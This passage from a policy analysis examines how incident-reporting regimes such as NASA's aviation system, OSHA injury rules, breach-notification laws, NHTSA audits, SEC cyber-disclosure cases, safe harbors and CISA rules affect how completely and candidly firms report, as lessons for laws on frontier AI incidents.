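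NASA concedes that voluntary reports are not a representative sample. It argues that they need not be, because an airport can repaint a confusing runway marking without knowing how many pilots it has confused. Reports can also set a minimum. If 40 crews describe the same misunderstanding, after analysts have removed duplicate accounts of the same flight, it has happened at least 40 times. The reports are therefore useful as warnings, but they do not help an agency decide which of two hazards is more common. To track the rates of different events, NASA tried surveying pilots directly. It intended the survey to become permanent, but the project was cut back in January 2007, according to *Aviation Safety*, a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

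Confidentiality also reduces accountability. Bond told Congress that the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, and that the waiver had prevented it from pursuing another 116, about a quarter of the combined total. Congressman John Burton replied that in about 28% of the blocked cases the FAA had failed to ask NASA in time whether a report existed. Even without those cases, more than 80 pilots would have escaped a penalty.

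### Other recipients without the power to punish

Several other American bodies have received incident information without being able to punish the firms involved. They differ from NASA in ways that affect what can be learned from them.

| Recipient | Who provides the information | Is there a duty to report? | Who can punish the underlying conduct? | Does the recipient hide the source from them? |
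|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA | Individual aviation staff | No | FAA | Yes, except for accidents and crimes |
| Chemical Safety Board | Firms | Yes, within eight hours | Environmental and workplace safety agencies | No |
| SafeOCS | Offshore oil and gas companies | For some equipment failures | Offshore safety regulator | Yes |
| Cyber Safety Review Board | Firms it chose to question | No | Various agencies | No |

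The US Chemical Safety Board investigates chemical accidents. It can subpoena evidence but cannot fine anyone, and the law bars people suing for damages from using its conclusions as evidence. Since March 2020 firms have had to tell it within eight hours about any accidental release that kills or seriously injures someone or causes at least $1 million of property damage. The firm gives the number of casualties, the amount released and the cost of the damage only if it knows them, and it can correct the report for 30 days without penalty.

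Firms have filed roughly 100 reports a year, but that count does not show how many releases they kept quiet. A fatal explosion is hard to hide because ambulances and reporters arrive. Property damage is easier to leave out, since the firm makes the estimate and nobody outside may see the repair bill. If a firm estimated the damage at $900,000 within the first eight hours, the accident would stay out of the board's files even if the final cost were three times as high, unless the firm revisited the estimate.

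The board cannot fine firms, but when it suspects that one has failed to report an incident, it refers the case to the Environmental Protection Agency, which can seek penalties. If a worker dies, the employer must also tell the Occupational Safety and Health Administration within eight hours, and that agency can fine the employer for unsafe conditions. A firm deciding whether to call the board therefore faces much the same consequences as it would if the board had enforcement powers of its own.

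SafeOCS, which covers offshore oil and gas, comes closer to the NASA model. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement regulates the rigs and can fine their operators, but the Bureau of Transportation Statistics collects the reports. Under a federal statistics law, its staff can be imprisoned for revealing which company filed which report. Since 2016 operators have had to report failures of blowout preventers, the valves that seal a well when it goes out of control. They reported more than 1,000 component failures a year in 2017 and 2018, although some companies that were drilling then reported none.

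A company that files nothing may have had no failures or may have concealed them. The law that protects companies that report also bars the statistics bureau from telling the regulator which companies filed, making it harder for the regulator to identify those that don't. SafeOCS also collects voluntary reports of near misses. Only a minority of companies take part, though they include some of the largest producers.

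The US government created the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022 as a panel of officials and private experts. The board picked major cyber incidents and asked the firms involved to explain them, but it received no incident reports and had no subpoena power. One review concerned Chinese hackers who used a stolen Microsoft signing key in 2023 to read the email of senior American officials, including the commerce secretary.

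In September 2023 Microsoft announced that the hackers had probably found the key in a crash dump, a copy of a computer's memory saved when software fails. In November it told the board that it had no evidence of this. It corrected the public statement only in March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about its plans to do so. The board's report, published the next month, called the intrusion preventable.

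The board had no legal power over Microsoft, but it got the company to correct a public statement that had been wrong for six months. The prospect of a critical public report probably helped, as did the fact that the government is one of Microsoft's largest customers. A firm with less to lose could have declined to answer. The case is also not evidence that firms will volunteer incidents to such a body, because a government department discovered the intrusion and told Microsoft about it. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members, partway through a review of Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies.

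### Pilots are not firms

All the reporters in NASA's figures for February 2026 are individuals, including 4,695 airline and air taxi pilots and 1,302 flight attendants. Airlines that want leniency for their own violations go to the FAA, which forgoes civil penalties if the airline finds, discloses and promptly corrects the violation (FAA, 2021). GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1992) found that this disclosure programme had made only limited progress.

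A pilot who reports a mistake mainly fears losing their licence, and the FAA can remove most of that fear with a waiver. A firm also fears losing customers and being sued, and the reporting model showed that these risks remain even if the agency receiving the report cannot fine the firm.

It is also harder to keep a firm anonymous than a pilot. A report of a misread altitude could have come from any of thousands of pilots, even before NASA removes the airline's name. Only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, so a description of what a model did, or of the systems it broke into, would often identify the developer to anyone who follows the industry.

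Firms also write reports differently from individual pilots. A pilot knows what happened in the cockpit and can describe it that evening. Cruise's report passed through many hands, and sending the same draft to a confidential agency would not have restored the missing sentence. NASA has made a related point about airlines' internal reporting programmes, where managers may be tempted to suppress information that makes the company look bad.

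Laws on frontier AI incidents require the developer to report, so the Chemical Safety Board and SafeOCS are closer precedents than NASA, though there is much less evidence about them. The NASA model would suit a separate channel for the developer's staff. In aviation, Wei and Heim count at least eight voluntary FAA programmes for different groups of employees. But AI engineers hold no licence that a regulator could suspend, so a penalty waiver like the one pilots receive would do little for them. They have more to fear from their employer, so their channel would have to keep their names from the company as carefully as NASA keeps pilots' names from the FAA.

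## What changes when an agency can check reports and punish silence?

NASA persuades pilots to report by protecting them, but a law that requires firms to report depends on the agency's ability to check reports and punish firms that don't file them. The reporting of workplace injuries in the United States shows how firms behave when the law strictly requires reports but checks are weak.

### How many injuries employers leave out

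Since January 2015, American employers have had to report any work-related death to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) within eight hours, and any work-related amputation, loss of an eye or inpatient hospitalization within 24 hours. Previously, they had to report hospitalizations only when an incident hospitalized at least three workers. By April 2017, employers had reported 4,185 deaths and 23,282 severe injuries, according to the U.S. Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *OSHA Needs to Improve the Guidance for Its Fatality and Severe Injury* (2018). David Michaels, who ran OSHA when the rule took effect, estimated that employers were failing to report perhaps half or more of severe injuries.

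The estimate rests partly on workers' compensation claims, which injured workers file for their own reasons. Massachusetts health officials used those claims to identify 120 of the most serious amputations and found that employers had reported 38 (32%).

Michigan has the most thorough check on employers' injury reports. *Evaluation of the characteristics of workers injured on the job requiring hospitalization* (Reilly, Wang and Rosenman, 2022) compared those reports with records from all 134 of the state's hospitals, matching cases by worker's name, company, date and injury. The hospitals identified 2,238 injured workers from 2016 to 2018, and employers had reported 611 of them, or 27%.

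The study's headline figure is higher, at 43.6%. The researchers divided the 1,260 workers whom employers reported, including 649 whom the hospital system had missed, by the 2,887 workers who appeared on either list. The result is likely to be too high because it assumes that the two lists together are complete. If hospitals missed 649 workers whom employers reported, they probably also missed some whom employers did not report.

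Capture-recapture estimates how many cases are missing from both lists. If the hospital list is a fair sample of all the injuries, employers reported about 27% of a total of about 4,600. The 27% would be too low if some injuries on both lists weren't matched, and too high if both lists favored conspicuous cases, as such lists usually do. Meurs, Junger and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating The Number Of Ransomware Attacks*, applied the same technique to attacks on Dutch businesses, using police reports and two other sources.

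Some reports are missing because employers do not know they have to file them. Michaels found that many small and medium-sized employers did not know about the new rule. In Michigan, companies with ten or fewer employees were the least likely to comply. Michigan employers also filed 257 reports that did not qualify, about one in six of their reports. Many of these concerned heart attacks, car crashes or hospital visits without an overnight stay.

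Other employers kept quiet because they thought silence was cheap, and a rough calculation suggests they were right. Inspections of Michigan workplaces where someone had been hospitalised led to average fines of about $2,200. Nationally, OSHA carried out an inspection for about 38% of reports, so a report cost an employer about $830 in expected fines. In 2016 OSHA raised its standard penalty for not reporting a severe injury from $1,000 to $5,000. An employer that OSHA caught hiding an injury would therefore pay about $7,200, and silence was the cheaper choice if the chance of being caught was below about 12%. (This mixes state and federal figures, and it leaves out the cost of fixing the hazard, which would make silence more attractive.)

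The U.S. Department of Labor Office of Inspector General examined 21 cases that employers had reported two to 47 days after the incident and concluded that OSHA should have issued penalties in 17 of them but had not. Some OSHA officials told the auditors that they could rely only on what employers reported. Nine states that run their own programmes answered a survey, and three of them used compensation claims to look for missing reports.

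OSHA let employers investigate 14,834 incidents themselves and did not monitor any of those investigations for accuracy. Employers also had a separate duty to file annual injury summaries, but GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2021) estimated that they had filed none for more than half of the establishments covered.

Missing reports affect safety. When Michigan inspectors visited 465 workplaces, typically one to five months after a worker went to hospital, 246 of the employers had still not corrected the hazard.

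### Breaches the public never hears about

Data breaches have no equivalent of hospital records, so Bisogni, Asghari and van Eeten (2017), in *Estimating the size of the iceberg from its tip*, used the differences between American state laws. They assumed that a firm in a given industry is equally likely to suffer a breach in any state. Under that assumption, if Ohio's hospitals disclose fewer breaches per hospital than Maryland's, the cause is either the law or other state characteristics that the researchers could control for. They fitted a statistical model to 1,502 breaches made public in 2014 and 2015.

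| Feature of state law | Difference in publicly known breaches | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney general receives notices and publishes them | +43% | +7% to +93% |
| Attorney general receives notices but does not publish them | +5% | −14% to +28% |
| Firms must also notify credit agencies | +34% | +11% to +61% |
| Firms may stay silent if they judge harm unlikely | −21% | −35% to −3% |
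| Law caps the penalty for not notifying | −5% | −20% to +12% |
| Customers can sue over a missing notice | +13% | −6% to +35% |

The model predicts that 1,264 breaches would have become public in 2015, instead of 781, if every state had published notices, required firms to notify credit agencies and dropped the exemption for harmless breaches. Firms had properly notified customers of many of the 483 missing breaches, but no journalist or official had made them public. The exemption allowed firms to keep quiet about most of the rest. The 483 is therefore not an estimate of lawbreaking, and breaches that firms illegally hid or never noticed would be additional.

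The results are also uncertain because the database records a breach in the state where the firm has its headquarters, which may not be where its customers live. When Bisogni and colleagues excluded finance and general business, the industries with the most multistate firms, only the effect of notifying credit agencies held up. The effect of the exemption disappeared, and the effect of publication was no longer statistically significant.

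The weak results for penalties come from comparing laws that cap the fine with laws that do not, since every state law penalises silence. The study does not measure how often firms pay these fines. The results fit the reporting model, in which a larger maximum fine achieves little if the firm does not expect to be caught. Credit agencies may matter because each additional organisation that knows about a breach makes it harder to hide.

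The time between an attack and the firm's report increased significantly after 2017, according to Australian research on American attorney general data described in UNSW BusinessThink's *Data breach reporting crisis*. That interval includes the time it takes to detect an attack, so firms may not have become slower to report attacks they knew about.

### What Honda left out for 11 years

Carmakers must send NHTSA quarterly reports of deaths and injuries attributed to their vehicles, so that the agency can spot dangerous defects early. Between July 2003 and June 2014, Honda left out 1,729 such claims. Eight involved ruptured Takata air bags, as Nawaguna (2015) reported in *Honda will pay 70 million in fines for not reporting car deaths*. Those air bags later led to very large recalls.

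In its settlement with NHTSA, Honda acknowledged that it had left some claims out of its reports because staff failed to enter the date the claims arrived, and others because of faulty coding. It had also read the phrase "notice received by a manufacturer" too narrowly, which excluded some documents from third parties. Honda admitted that it had learned of the omissions in 2011 but took no action for three years, according to the Daily Herald's *Honda fined $70 million for not reporting death, injury complaints*.

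A third-party audit ordered by federal regulators uncovered Honda's omissions, according to Automotive Fleet's *NHTSA Fines Honda $70M for Lapses in Reporting* (2015). Honda paid $35 million for the deaths and injuries it had not reported, or about $20,000 for each one, and another $35 million for leaving out warranty claims and similar records. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2015) reported that NHTSA had issued more than $126 million in penalties in 2014, more than in the previous 43 years combined. So for most of the time Honda was under-reporting, a carmaker had little reason to expect a large fine.

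The settlement probably improved Honda's reports more than the fine did. It gave Honda 30 days to confirm which missing incidents involved ruptured air bags and 60 days to supply all the missing death and injury reports. Honda also had to pay for two outside audits, publish the results, and give up the right to withhold any part of the audit reports as legally privileged. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2016) records that Honda completed these obligations. The file became fuller, but only because the agency required it. Only another audit could show whether Honda's routine reports have been complete since then.

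### Late reports are easier to catch than missing ones

No one could have found Honda's missing reports by looking only at NHTSA's file. Late reports are much easier to find, because the form includes both the incident date and the filing date.

In August 2025, NHTSA (2025) opened an audit of Tesla, whose reports of crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance had often arrived several months or more after the crash. Most of those reports were due within one or five days of Tesla receiving notice of the crash. Tesla submitted many of the late reports in a single batch and blamed a fault in its data collection, which it told the agency it had fixed.

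If the fault kept Tesla from learning of the crashes, the reporting period may not have started when they happened. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) therefore asks Tesla to state and document when it first received notice of each incident, and to list every system failure since August 2021 that might have affected reporting. It lists more than 100 late reports and, citing a newspaper article, asks why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people. An incomplete or late answer can bring the same daily fines as a late crash report. Even with an extension, Tesla had to send whatever it had by 21 November 2025.

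Tesla responded on that date and asked the agency to keep the marked parts permanently confidential. It argued in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) that competitors could learn from them and that "nefarious actors" could use them to smear its brand. The audit was still open in April 2026, according to *NHTSA Ends 15-Month Tesla Smart Summon Probe* (2026), a blog post by TParts, which sells Tesla parts. The audit has not yet established whether the delays were an honest mistake, and it has led to no known penalty.

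The US Department of Health and Human Services has reached settlements with hospital groups that reported health data breaches late or incompletely. In 2017 Presence Health, in Illinois, paid $475,000 in the first settlement over late breach notification. It had lost paper operating-room schedules listing 836 patients and told the department 101 days after discovering the loss, when the limit was 60 days. In 2019 Sentara Hospitals, in Virginia, paid $2.175 million, partly because it had sent 577 patients' details to the wrong addresses but reported a breach affecting only eight. It had wrongly concluded that a letter without medical details did not count. The department found the other 569 only because it investigated a complaint.

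An agency that mostly punishes lateness gives firms that have already missed the deadline a reason not to file at all. Filing late reveals the violation, while a firm that never files is penalized only if someone else uncovers the incident. To avoid this, the agency needs to penalize silence much more heavily than lateness and have some way of finding firms that never file.

### Punishing a misleading report

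A firm can also file a misleading report on time. In October 2024 the SEC charged four technology companies with making misleading disclosures about intrusions linked to compromised SolarWinds software, which Russian hackers had used to enter thousands of organisations. Unisys paid $4 million, Avaya $1 million, Check Point $995,000 and Mimecast $990,000, according to *SEC Charges Four Companies With Misleading Cyber Disclosures*, the SEC announcement reprinted by Dissent (2024). All four settled without admitting or denying the findings.

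The law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Charges Four Companies With Misleading Cyber Disclosures* describes two ways the companies misled investors. Check Point and Unisys kept describing cyberattacks in generic or hypothetical terms after they knew hackers had broken in. Avaya and Mimecast disclosed the breach but left out details the SEC considered important. For example, Avaya mentioned a limited number of emails when it knew the intruders had also accessed at least 145 shared files.

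California's suit over 23andMe, a genetic testing company, concerns what the company told customers. In 2023 an intruder used passwords stolen from other websites to enter about 14,000 accounts, then exploited a coding error to collect data on nearly 7 million people. 23andMe told the public that it had suffered no security incident within its systems. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sues Chrome Holding Co., Formerly Known as 23andMe* (2026), the company was meanwhile negotiating with the intruder and paying a ransom. In return, the intruder was to remove damaging information about the breach and tell the company about weaknesses in its systems, including some used in the attack.

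If the allegations are true, the ransom talks matter more than the wording. A company could sincerely blame its customers' reused passwords, but not after the intruder had described flaws in the company's own code. Outsiders probably could not have learned of the talks without an investigation. The suit was filed more than two and a half years after the breach, when the company was already in bankruptcy, so even a large penalty might do little to deter firms in similar trouble.

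### Do penalties make reports fuller or thinner?

Supporters of penalties argue that firms will tell the truth if the penalties for lies and omissions are large enough. Critics reply that a regulator could later call any added sentence false, so firms that fear penalties let their lawyers write short, vague reports. The stronger effect should depend on what the agency punishes. If it punishes only false statements, firms are safest disclosing very little. The SEC also punished vagueness and omission, which makes a thin report risky too.

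Two of the SEC's five commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, dissented from the 2024 cases and warned that companies afraid of being judged in hindsight would fill their filings with unimportant detail. Greenberg Traurig found more detail in recent cyberattack filings, which fits that warning better than it fits the thin-report theory. But the increase could also be because companies now report unclear cases under the voluntary heading.

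Enforcement has since fallen sharply. Winston & Strawn's *SEC and SolarWinds Litigation Dismissed Following Joint Stipulation* (2025) counts 52 SEC actions in 2025 from the final months of the Biden administration and four under the Trump administration. In November 2025 the SEC also dropped its case against SolarWinds itself. If fear of the SEC was making filings longer, they should now get shorter, especially for incidents that only the SEC was likely to criticize. If fear was instead leading companies to leave out details, filings should now become more detailed.

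The evidence favours the view that the threat of punishment makes firms more likely to report, provided that the agency checks. Honda left its reports incomplete for years and corrected them after an audit, while employers who saw little risk in staying silent withheld reports of severe injuries. Raising the fine without raising the chance of discovery seems to do much less. In Michigan, the share of hospitalisations that employers reported rose only from 42% to 45% between 2016 and 2018, a change too small to distinguish from chance, even though OSHA had increased its federal penalty fivefold in 2016. However, Michigan runs its own enforcement, so its employers may not have faced the full increase. Very heavy fines can also lead firms to file needless reports, as American banks did.

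The evidence on candour is too thin to favour either side, but Check Point and Unisys used generic language before the SEC charged them with anything, when they already had reason to fear how customers and investors would react. At Cruise, lawyers and staff debated the wording of the crash report but left out the most important fact. Firms may therefore write guarded reports more from fear of what the reports would reveal about the incident than from fear of being penalised for the reports themselves.

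### Agencies check where they already suspect trouble

All these cases began with a sign that something was wrong.

| Case | What prompted the check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Honda | Suspected gaps in its reports | $70 million penalty |
| Sentara | A complaint | $2.175 million settlement |
| Tesla | Crash dates months before the reports | Audit open in April 2026 |
| Four technology companies | Links to a known cyberattack | Penalties of $990,000 to $4 million |
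| 23andMe | Stolen data offered for sale | Lawsuit filed in May 2026 |

The effect of checking is hard to measure when an agency audits the firms it already suspects. Suppose 100 of 1,000 firms are hiding incidents, and the agency uses tips to choose 50 firms to audit, 30 of which turn out to be hiding something. The rate of hiding is 60% among audited firms and about 7% among the rest. Someone who compared the two groups might conclude that audits make firms less honest. Someone who looked only at the audited firms might give the audits too much credit, because firms caught at their worst often improve anyway. Studies of inspections, including the Italian study of banks that filed more reports after inspectors visited, have to separate the effect of the visit from the reason for it.

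An agency can avoid this problem when counting missing reports by checking every employer. Michigan's researchers compared records from every hospital in the state, whether or not anyone suspected the employer. To find out whether checking changes behaviour, an agency could choose employers at random and warn them that it will compare their reports with compensation claims. If the warned employers then reported severe injuries more often than the others, the agency would have good evidence that the threat of a check increases reporting. It could also use the claims to count the injuries that each group still left out.

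## Do safe harbors make reports more candid?

Audits and fines increase the number of incidents reported, but there is little evidence that they make the reports more candid. Another approach is to protect those who report. Since the 1950s, American aviation officials have repeatedly introduced and withdrawn safe harbors and limits on how reports can be used.

### Near misses with and without immunity

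To learn why so many aircraft were nearly colliding, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then wrote American air safety rules, promised in February 1956 not to use pilots' reports of near misses to punish anyone. It could still punish violations it learned about in other ways. According to the FAA's *Special Civil Air Regulation SR-416A* (1959), the Board concluded after three years that new reports merely repeated old ones. The FAA, which had taken over the rules, ended the promise in July 1959 and began its own investigations of near misses, which could lead to punishment.

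By 1968 the FAA thought it lacked basic facts about how often aircraft nearly collided and why. The FAA's *Near Midair Collision Study* (1968) blamed fear of punishment for the missing reports, and noted that those it did receive often lacked useful detail. From 1 January 1968, the FAA promised that if anyone reported a near miss, it would take no action against any pilot or controller involved, even if its own investigation then uncovered a violation.

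The offer of immunity was meant to last a year, but the FAA's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1969) extended it to the end of 1971 so the agency could measure the effect of changes it was making after the study. The immunity then lapsed, but the FAA's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1972) still encouraged pilots to report and promised the agency's response would be "of a positive rather than disciplinary nature".

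The FAA counted 2,230 near misses in 1968 and published its analysis the following July as the *Near midair collision report of 1968*. According to a Congressional Research Service report (1987), the FAA recorded only 475 in 1983 and 589 in 1984. Pilots and crew reported 758 in 1985, about a third of the 1968 figure.

This fits the theory that immunity brings in reports, but the size of the difference isn't reliable. Since 1976 pilots had been able to report to NASA, which offered better protection than the FAA, so they reported some near misses there instead. The FAA had also publicised the 1968 study heavily and supplied postage-free forms. One change worked in the other direction, because air traffic controllers stopped asking pilots whether they intended to file a report and pilots had to volunteer one.

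The FAA's record-keeping was also poor. It originally published 286 near misses for 1983 and 299 for 1984. A consumer group obtained the raw reports from three of the FAA's nine regions and found many that had never reached the national database. The FAA then raised the 1984 figure by 97%, although what pilots reported had not changed. Such counts can help judge a safe harbor only if the agency logged reports the same way throughout.

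The reports also depended on pilots' opinions, because the FAA set no maximum distance for a near miss and counted any encounter that a pilot believed was one. Immunity could therefore have brought in more reports of trivial encounters as well as dangerous ones. The FAA judged about half of the 1968 near misses, roughly 1,100, to be hazardous. That is more than the total number of near misses reported to it in 1985.

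### Fifteen reports, then 980

Denmark's experience separates the effects of secrecy and punishment slightly better. In 1997 its freedom of information law forced the aviation regulator to release the contents of incident reports. By 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half the 1996 level, according to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by one of the regulator's directors. The penalties for mistakes had not changed, so the most likely reason is that people did not want their errors to appear in newspapers. Denmark's accident investigators also stopped sending the regulator supplementary information, which may account for some of the fall.

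Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) describes a law that the Danish parliament passed unanimously in 2001. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and airports must report safety incidents and can be fined if they don't. Officials who reveal a report commit an offence, and nobody can be prosecuted on the basis of a report they filed.

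The immunity has limits, according to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024). A reporter must file within 72 hours, and the immunity does not cover accidents, sabotage, gross negligence, or alcohol or drug use. An employer can still retrain a controller or take them off a particular position, as long as the purpose is safety and not punishment.

Danish air traffic controllers filed 980 reports in the first year of non-punitive reporting, up from 15 the year before, according to a case study by GAIN Working Group E, an international group of aviation safety specialists. Supporters of non-punitive reporting often quote these numbers, which exaggerate its effect because the law also required controllers to report many kinds of event that they had not reported before, such as equipment failures and departures from procedure. Reports of aircraft that came too close together, which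 controllers had most reason to fear filing, rose about threefold, from 15 to between 40 and 50. Pilots, who already had a reporting system, filed over 75% more reports.

The increase also lasted longer than a novelty effect would have. The regulator received 3,617 reports in 2002 and had averaged about 3,700 a year by March 2007.

But the law introduced the duty to report, the secrecy and the immunity on the same day, so the Danish figures cannot show which mattered most. The air traffic control company also wrote to every controller, held briefings, and set up a department of six investigators and recording specialists. The department told people who filed reports what it had found. Immunity without these efforts might have achieved much less, as the FAA learned in 1975.

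The reports also showed that private pilots were straying onto runways, mainly at one airport with a complicated layout and many training flights. The regulator ran a campaign in autumn 2002. Reported cases rose from 23 that year to 52 in 2003, probably because the campaign taught pilots what to report, and then fell to 9 by 2006. Since the total number of reports held steady, the fall was probably a real improvement in safety.

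None of these counts measures candour directly. *From Punitive Action to Confidential Reporting* (Dekker and Laursen, 2007) cites research that found confidential reports more candid than other reports, and notes that reporting can dry up when a court case threatens to expose the people who reported. Both points fit what happened in Denmark after 1997.

### Errors a computer has already recorded

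Immunity is worth most to people who expect to be caught. Suppose an air traffic controller lets two aircraft fly too close together, and the mistake would bring a suspension costing $5,000 in pay. If the chance of discovery is 5%, immunity saves the controller $250 on average. If it is 90%, immunity saves $4,500. A controller who would pay $500 to avoid the paperwork and embarrassment of a report will report only in the second case.

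In 1983 investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board compared stored radar data with the FAA's files and found several cases in which aircraft had flown closer than the rules allowed but nobody had filed a report. Air traffic controllers told them that a considerable share of errors went unreported. The FAA then installed software at its main control centres that recorded such errors automatically. Michal Tamuz's *The Impact of Computer Surveillance on Air Safety Reporting* (1987) found that controllers' reports then rose. Controllers who reported to NASA could keep their protection from penalties, and they had a good reason to want it now that computers were recording their errors. They were probably making about as many mistakes as before but reporting more of them.

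Immunity for reporting a mistake is useful even when a computer has already recorded it, because the recording does not explain why the mistake happened. The recording also gives the controller a reason to provide that explanation in exchange for immunity.

The Danish law creates the same pressure without a computer. If a pilot reports a controller's mistake, the report will not incriminate the controller if the controller has reported it too. Each knows that the other must report, so each has good reason to file first. A near miss always has at least two witnesses, which may help explain why immunity worked well for near misses in 1968. Immunity should work much less well for a mistake that only one person knows about.

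### Companies that confess to pollution

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has made firms a comparable offer since 1996. Its audit policy waives the punitive part of a fine for companies that find and disclose their own violations, but they must still pay the part that recovers the money they saved by breaking the law.

To have the entire punitive part of a penalty waived, a company must meet nine conditions. It must find the violation through a regular audit or similar system, not through monitoring the law already requires. It must tell the EPA in writing within 21 days of discovery, before an inspector or plaintiff finds the problem. It must then fix the violation, usually within 60 days, take steps to prevent a repeat and cooperate with the agency. The policy excludes repeated violations and those that caused serious harm. A company that meets every condition except the one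 about regular audits has the punitive part cut by 75%. The EPA will also generally not recommend criminal prosecution of a company that comes forward in good faith, although it may still pursue individuals.

Suppose a factory saved $200,000 by putting off new filters, and the EPA would normally add a $300,000 punitive fine. A factory that meets all nine conditions pays $200,000, and one that found the problem by luck pays $275,000. Neither profits from the violation, which partly answers the complaint that the policy lets polluters off.

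In one of the largest early cases, the telephone company GTE disclosed 600 violations at 314 sites in 1998 and paid $52,264, or about $87 per violation. Most of the violations were failures to tell local emergency planners about hazardous materials, such as the acid in backup batteries, or to prepare plans for fuel spills. Nobody had been poisoned, but planners and firefighters want that information.

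GTE's case seems to have been typical. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), by Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico, compared violations disclosed under the policy with those that the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. The disclosed violations were relatively minor, and companies were more likely to report missing paperwork than illegal emissions.

Pfaff and Sanchirico's comparison can't establish how many serious violations companies found and hid. Companies may use the policy to clear up trivial offences and keep quiet about serious ones. The reporting model predicts this, because a company that reports a serious leak still faces clean-up costs, angry neighbours and lawsuits that the EPA cannot waive. But the policy's terms would produce a similar result even if every company were honest. They exclude violations that caused serious harm and anything found through compulsory monitoring,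 which is how many factories discover that their emissions are too high.

Inspections also seem to prompt disclosures. In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that sites were more likely to disclose violations if the authorities had recently inspected them or taken other enforcement action against them. Sites were also more likely to disclose if they had immunity from prosecution for the violations they reported. As with the controllers, an offer of leniency matters more to a company that has recently been inspected.

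Toffel and Short's *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011) found that sites which disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves went on to comply better with the law and improve their environmental performance. Regulators also inspected these sites less often, which Toffel and Short thought the improvement justified.

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the policy, because a company that volunteers for this kind of scheme may have already decided to clean up, perhaps under a new manager, and would have improved anyway. Sarah Stafford, who found in 2007 that disclosing sites faced fewer later inspections, pointed out that a company could therefore admit a minor violation to keep inspectors from finding a major one. Toffel and Short's results suggest that most companies were not doing this, but an agency can guard against it cheaply by continuing to inspect some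 disclosers at random.

### The encryption exemption

A safe harbor can also reward the wrong behavior. Most American states' breach laws exempt a company from notifying its customers if the lost data was encrypted, or scrambled so that only someone with the key can read it. The federal health rule similarly covers only "unsecured" records. This is sensible enough, because a thief who steals an encrypted laptop without the key cannot read the data, and the exemption gives hospitals a reason to encrypt.

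In *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data* (2011), Amalia Miller and Catherine Tucker tested whether encryption reduced data losses at American hospitals. They found that publicised losses did not fall among hospitals that used encryption software, and that losses caused by staff fraud or lost computer equipment increased.

Because the laws excuse many hospitals from announcing the loss of encrypted data, publicised losses should have fallen even if hospitals were losing just as many laptops. The increase that Miller and Tucker found suggests that something else got worse. Encryption does not stop an employee who has the password, and a hospital that thinks its data is safe may become careless about who can open it or take it home. Hospitals may also have bought encryption because they already had more digital records to lose or had already had trouble, in which case the finding would partly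 reflect which hospitals chose to encrypt.

The exemption rewards a company for having encryption, whether or not the encryption protected anyone. It also excuses the company from reporting, so the agency lacks the information to check. The law could instead require a hospital to send the agency a short confidential notice of every loss of data, encrypted or not, and let encryption excuse it only from writing to patients. Hospitals would still have an incentive to encrypt, and the agency would find out when encryption had failed.

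### Reports that cannot be used as evidence

Some laws don't change the penalties but restrict what officials can do with the report. Under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, American companies in sectors such as energy, water and finance will have to report serious cyberattacks to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours of reasonably believing one has occurred. They will have 24 hours to report a ransom payment.

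In return, no federal, state or local agency may regulate or punish a company using information obtained solely through the report, unless the agency accepts the CISA report in place of its own. Courts cannot admit the report, or any draft written only to prepare it, as evidence. Nobody can sue a company for filing, and the public cannot obtain the report under freedom of information law.

A company that doesn't report loses much of this protection. CISA can ask it for information and then issue a subpoena, and whatever the company hands over in response may go to prosecutors and regulators. Because the same facts would have been protected in a report, companies have a reason to report even without the threat of a large fine.

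CISA proposed rules in April 2024, missed the October 2025 deadline for the final version, and moved its target to May 2026. Companies don't have to report until a final rule takes effect, so there is no track record yet for judging whether the protections make them more forthcoming.

Australia adopted a similar approach in 2024, after complaints that companies were calling their lawyers before they called the government. In 2021, Rachel Noble, then head of the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber defence agency, told a parliamentary committee about a company that took days to cooperate after an attack. Attackers got into its network again three months later. Under the new "limited use" rules, regulators cannot use information that a company volunteers to the directorate or the national cyber coordinator to bring civil or regulatory action against it. Businesses with a turnover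 above A$3 million must also report a ransom payment within 72 hours of making it, and that report has similar protection.

Under the Australian rules, a regulator can still use its own powers to demand the same facts from the company, so the rules are not an amnesty. Most use restrictions work this way, including the American promise of 1956, so a report can still lead a regulator to evidence. If the hotel group's report mentions the alert that nobody opened on 16 March, for example, a regulator that has read it knows which log to demand. The FAA's rule on NASA reports also protects information derived from a report, but this makes it harder to punish anyone, because the agency may have to prove that it would have found the evidence anyway.

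A vague promise of protection may do little to encourage candid reports. New Zealand bars prosecutors from using compulsory aviation reports unless the reporter gave false information or caused "unnecessary danger", which the regulator interprets narrowly to mean recklessness. But the country's aviation law also made carelessness an offence. The regulator told GAIN Working Group E that it could not fully convince pilots that its director would always be lenient, and that many thought twice before reporting. Airlines' internal schemes have the same weakness. Alaska Airlines promised not to discipline staff who took part in an investigation of their errors, except in narrow circumstances. One of these was a "series of errors", defined as "anything over one", and managers decided whether the series showed a lack of care.

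### What lawyers keep out of writing

Neither the EPA's discount nor a regulator's leniency protects a company from lawsuits by its customers. After a large data breach, American companies can expect to be sued within days, and the plaintiffs' lawyers will ask for every document about what went wrong. The most damaging document is usually the report by the forensic consultants who investigated the attack.

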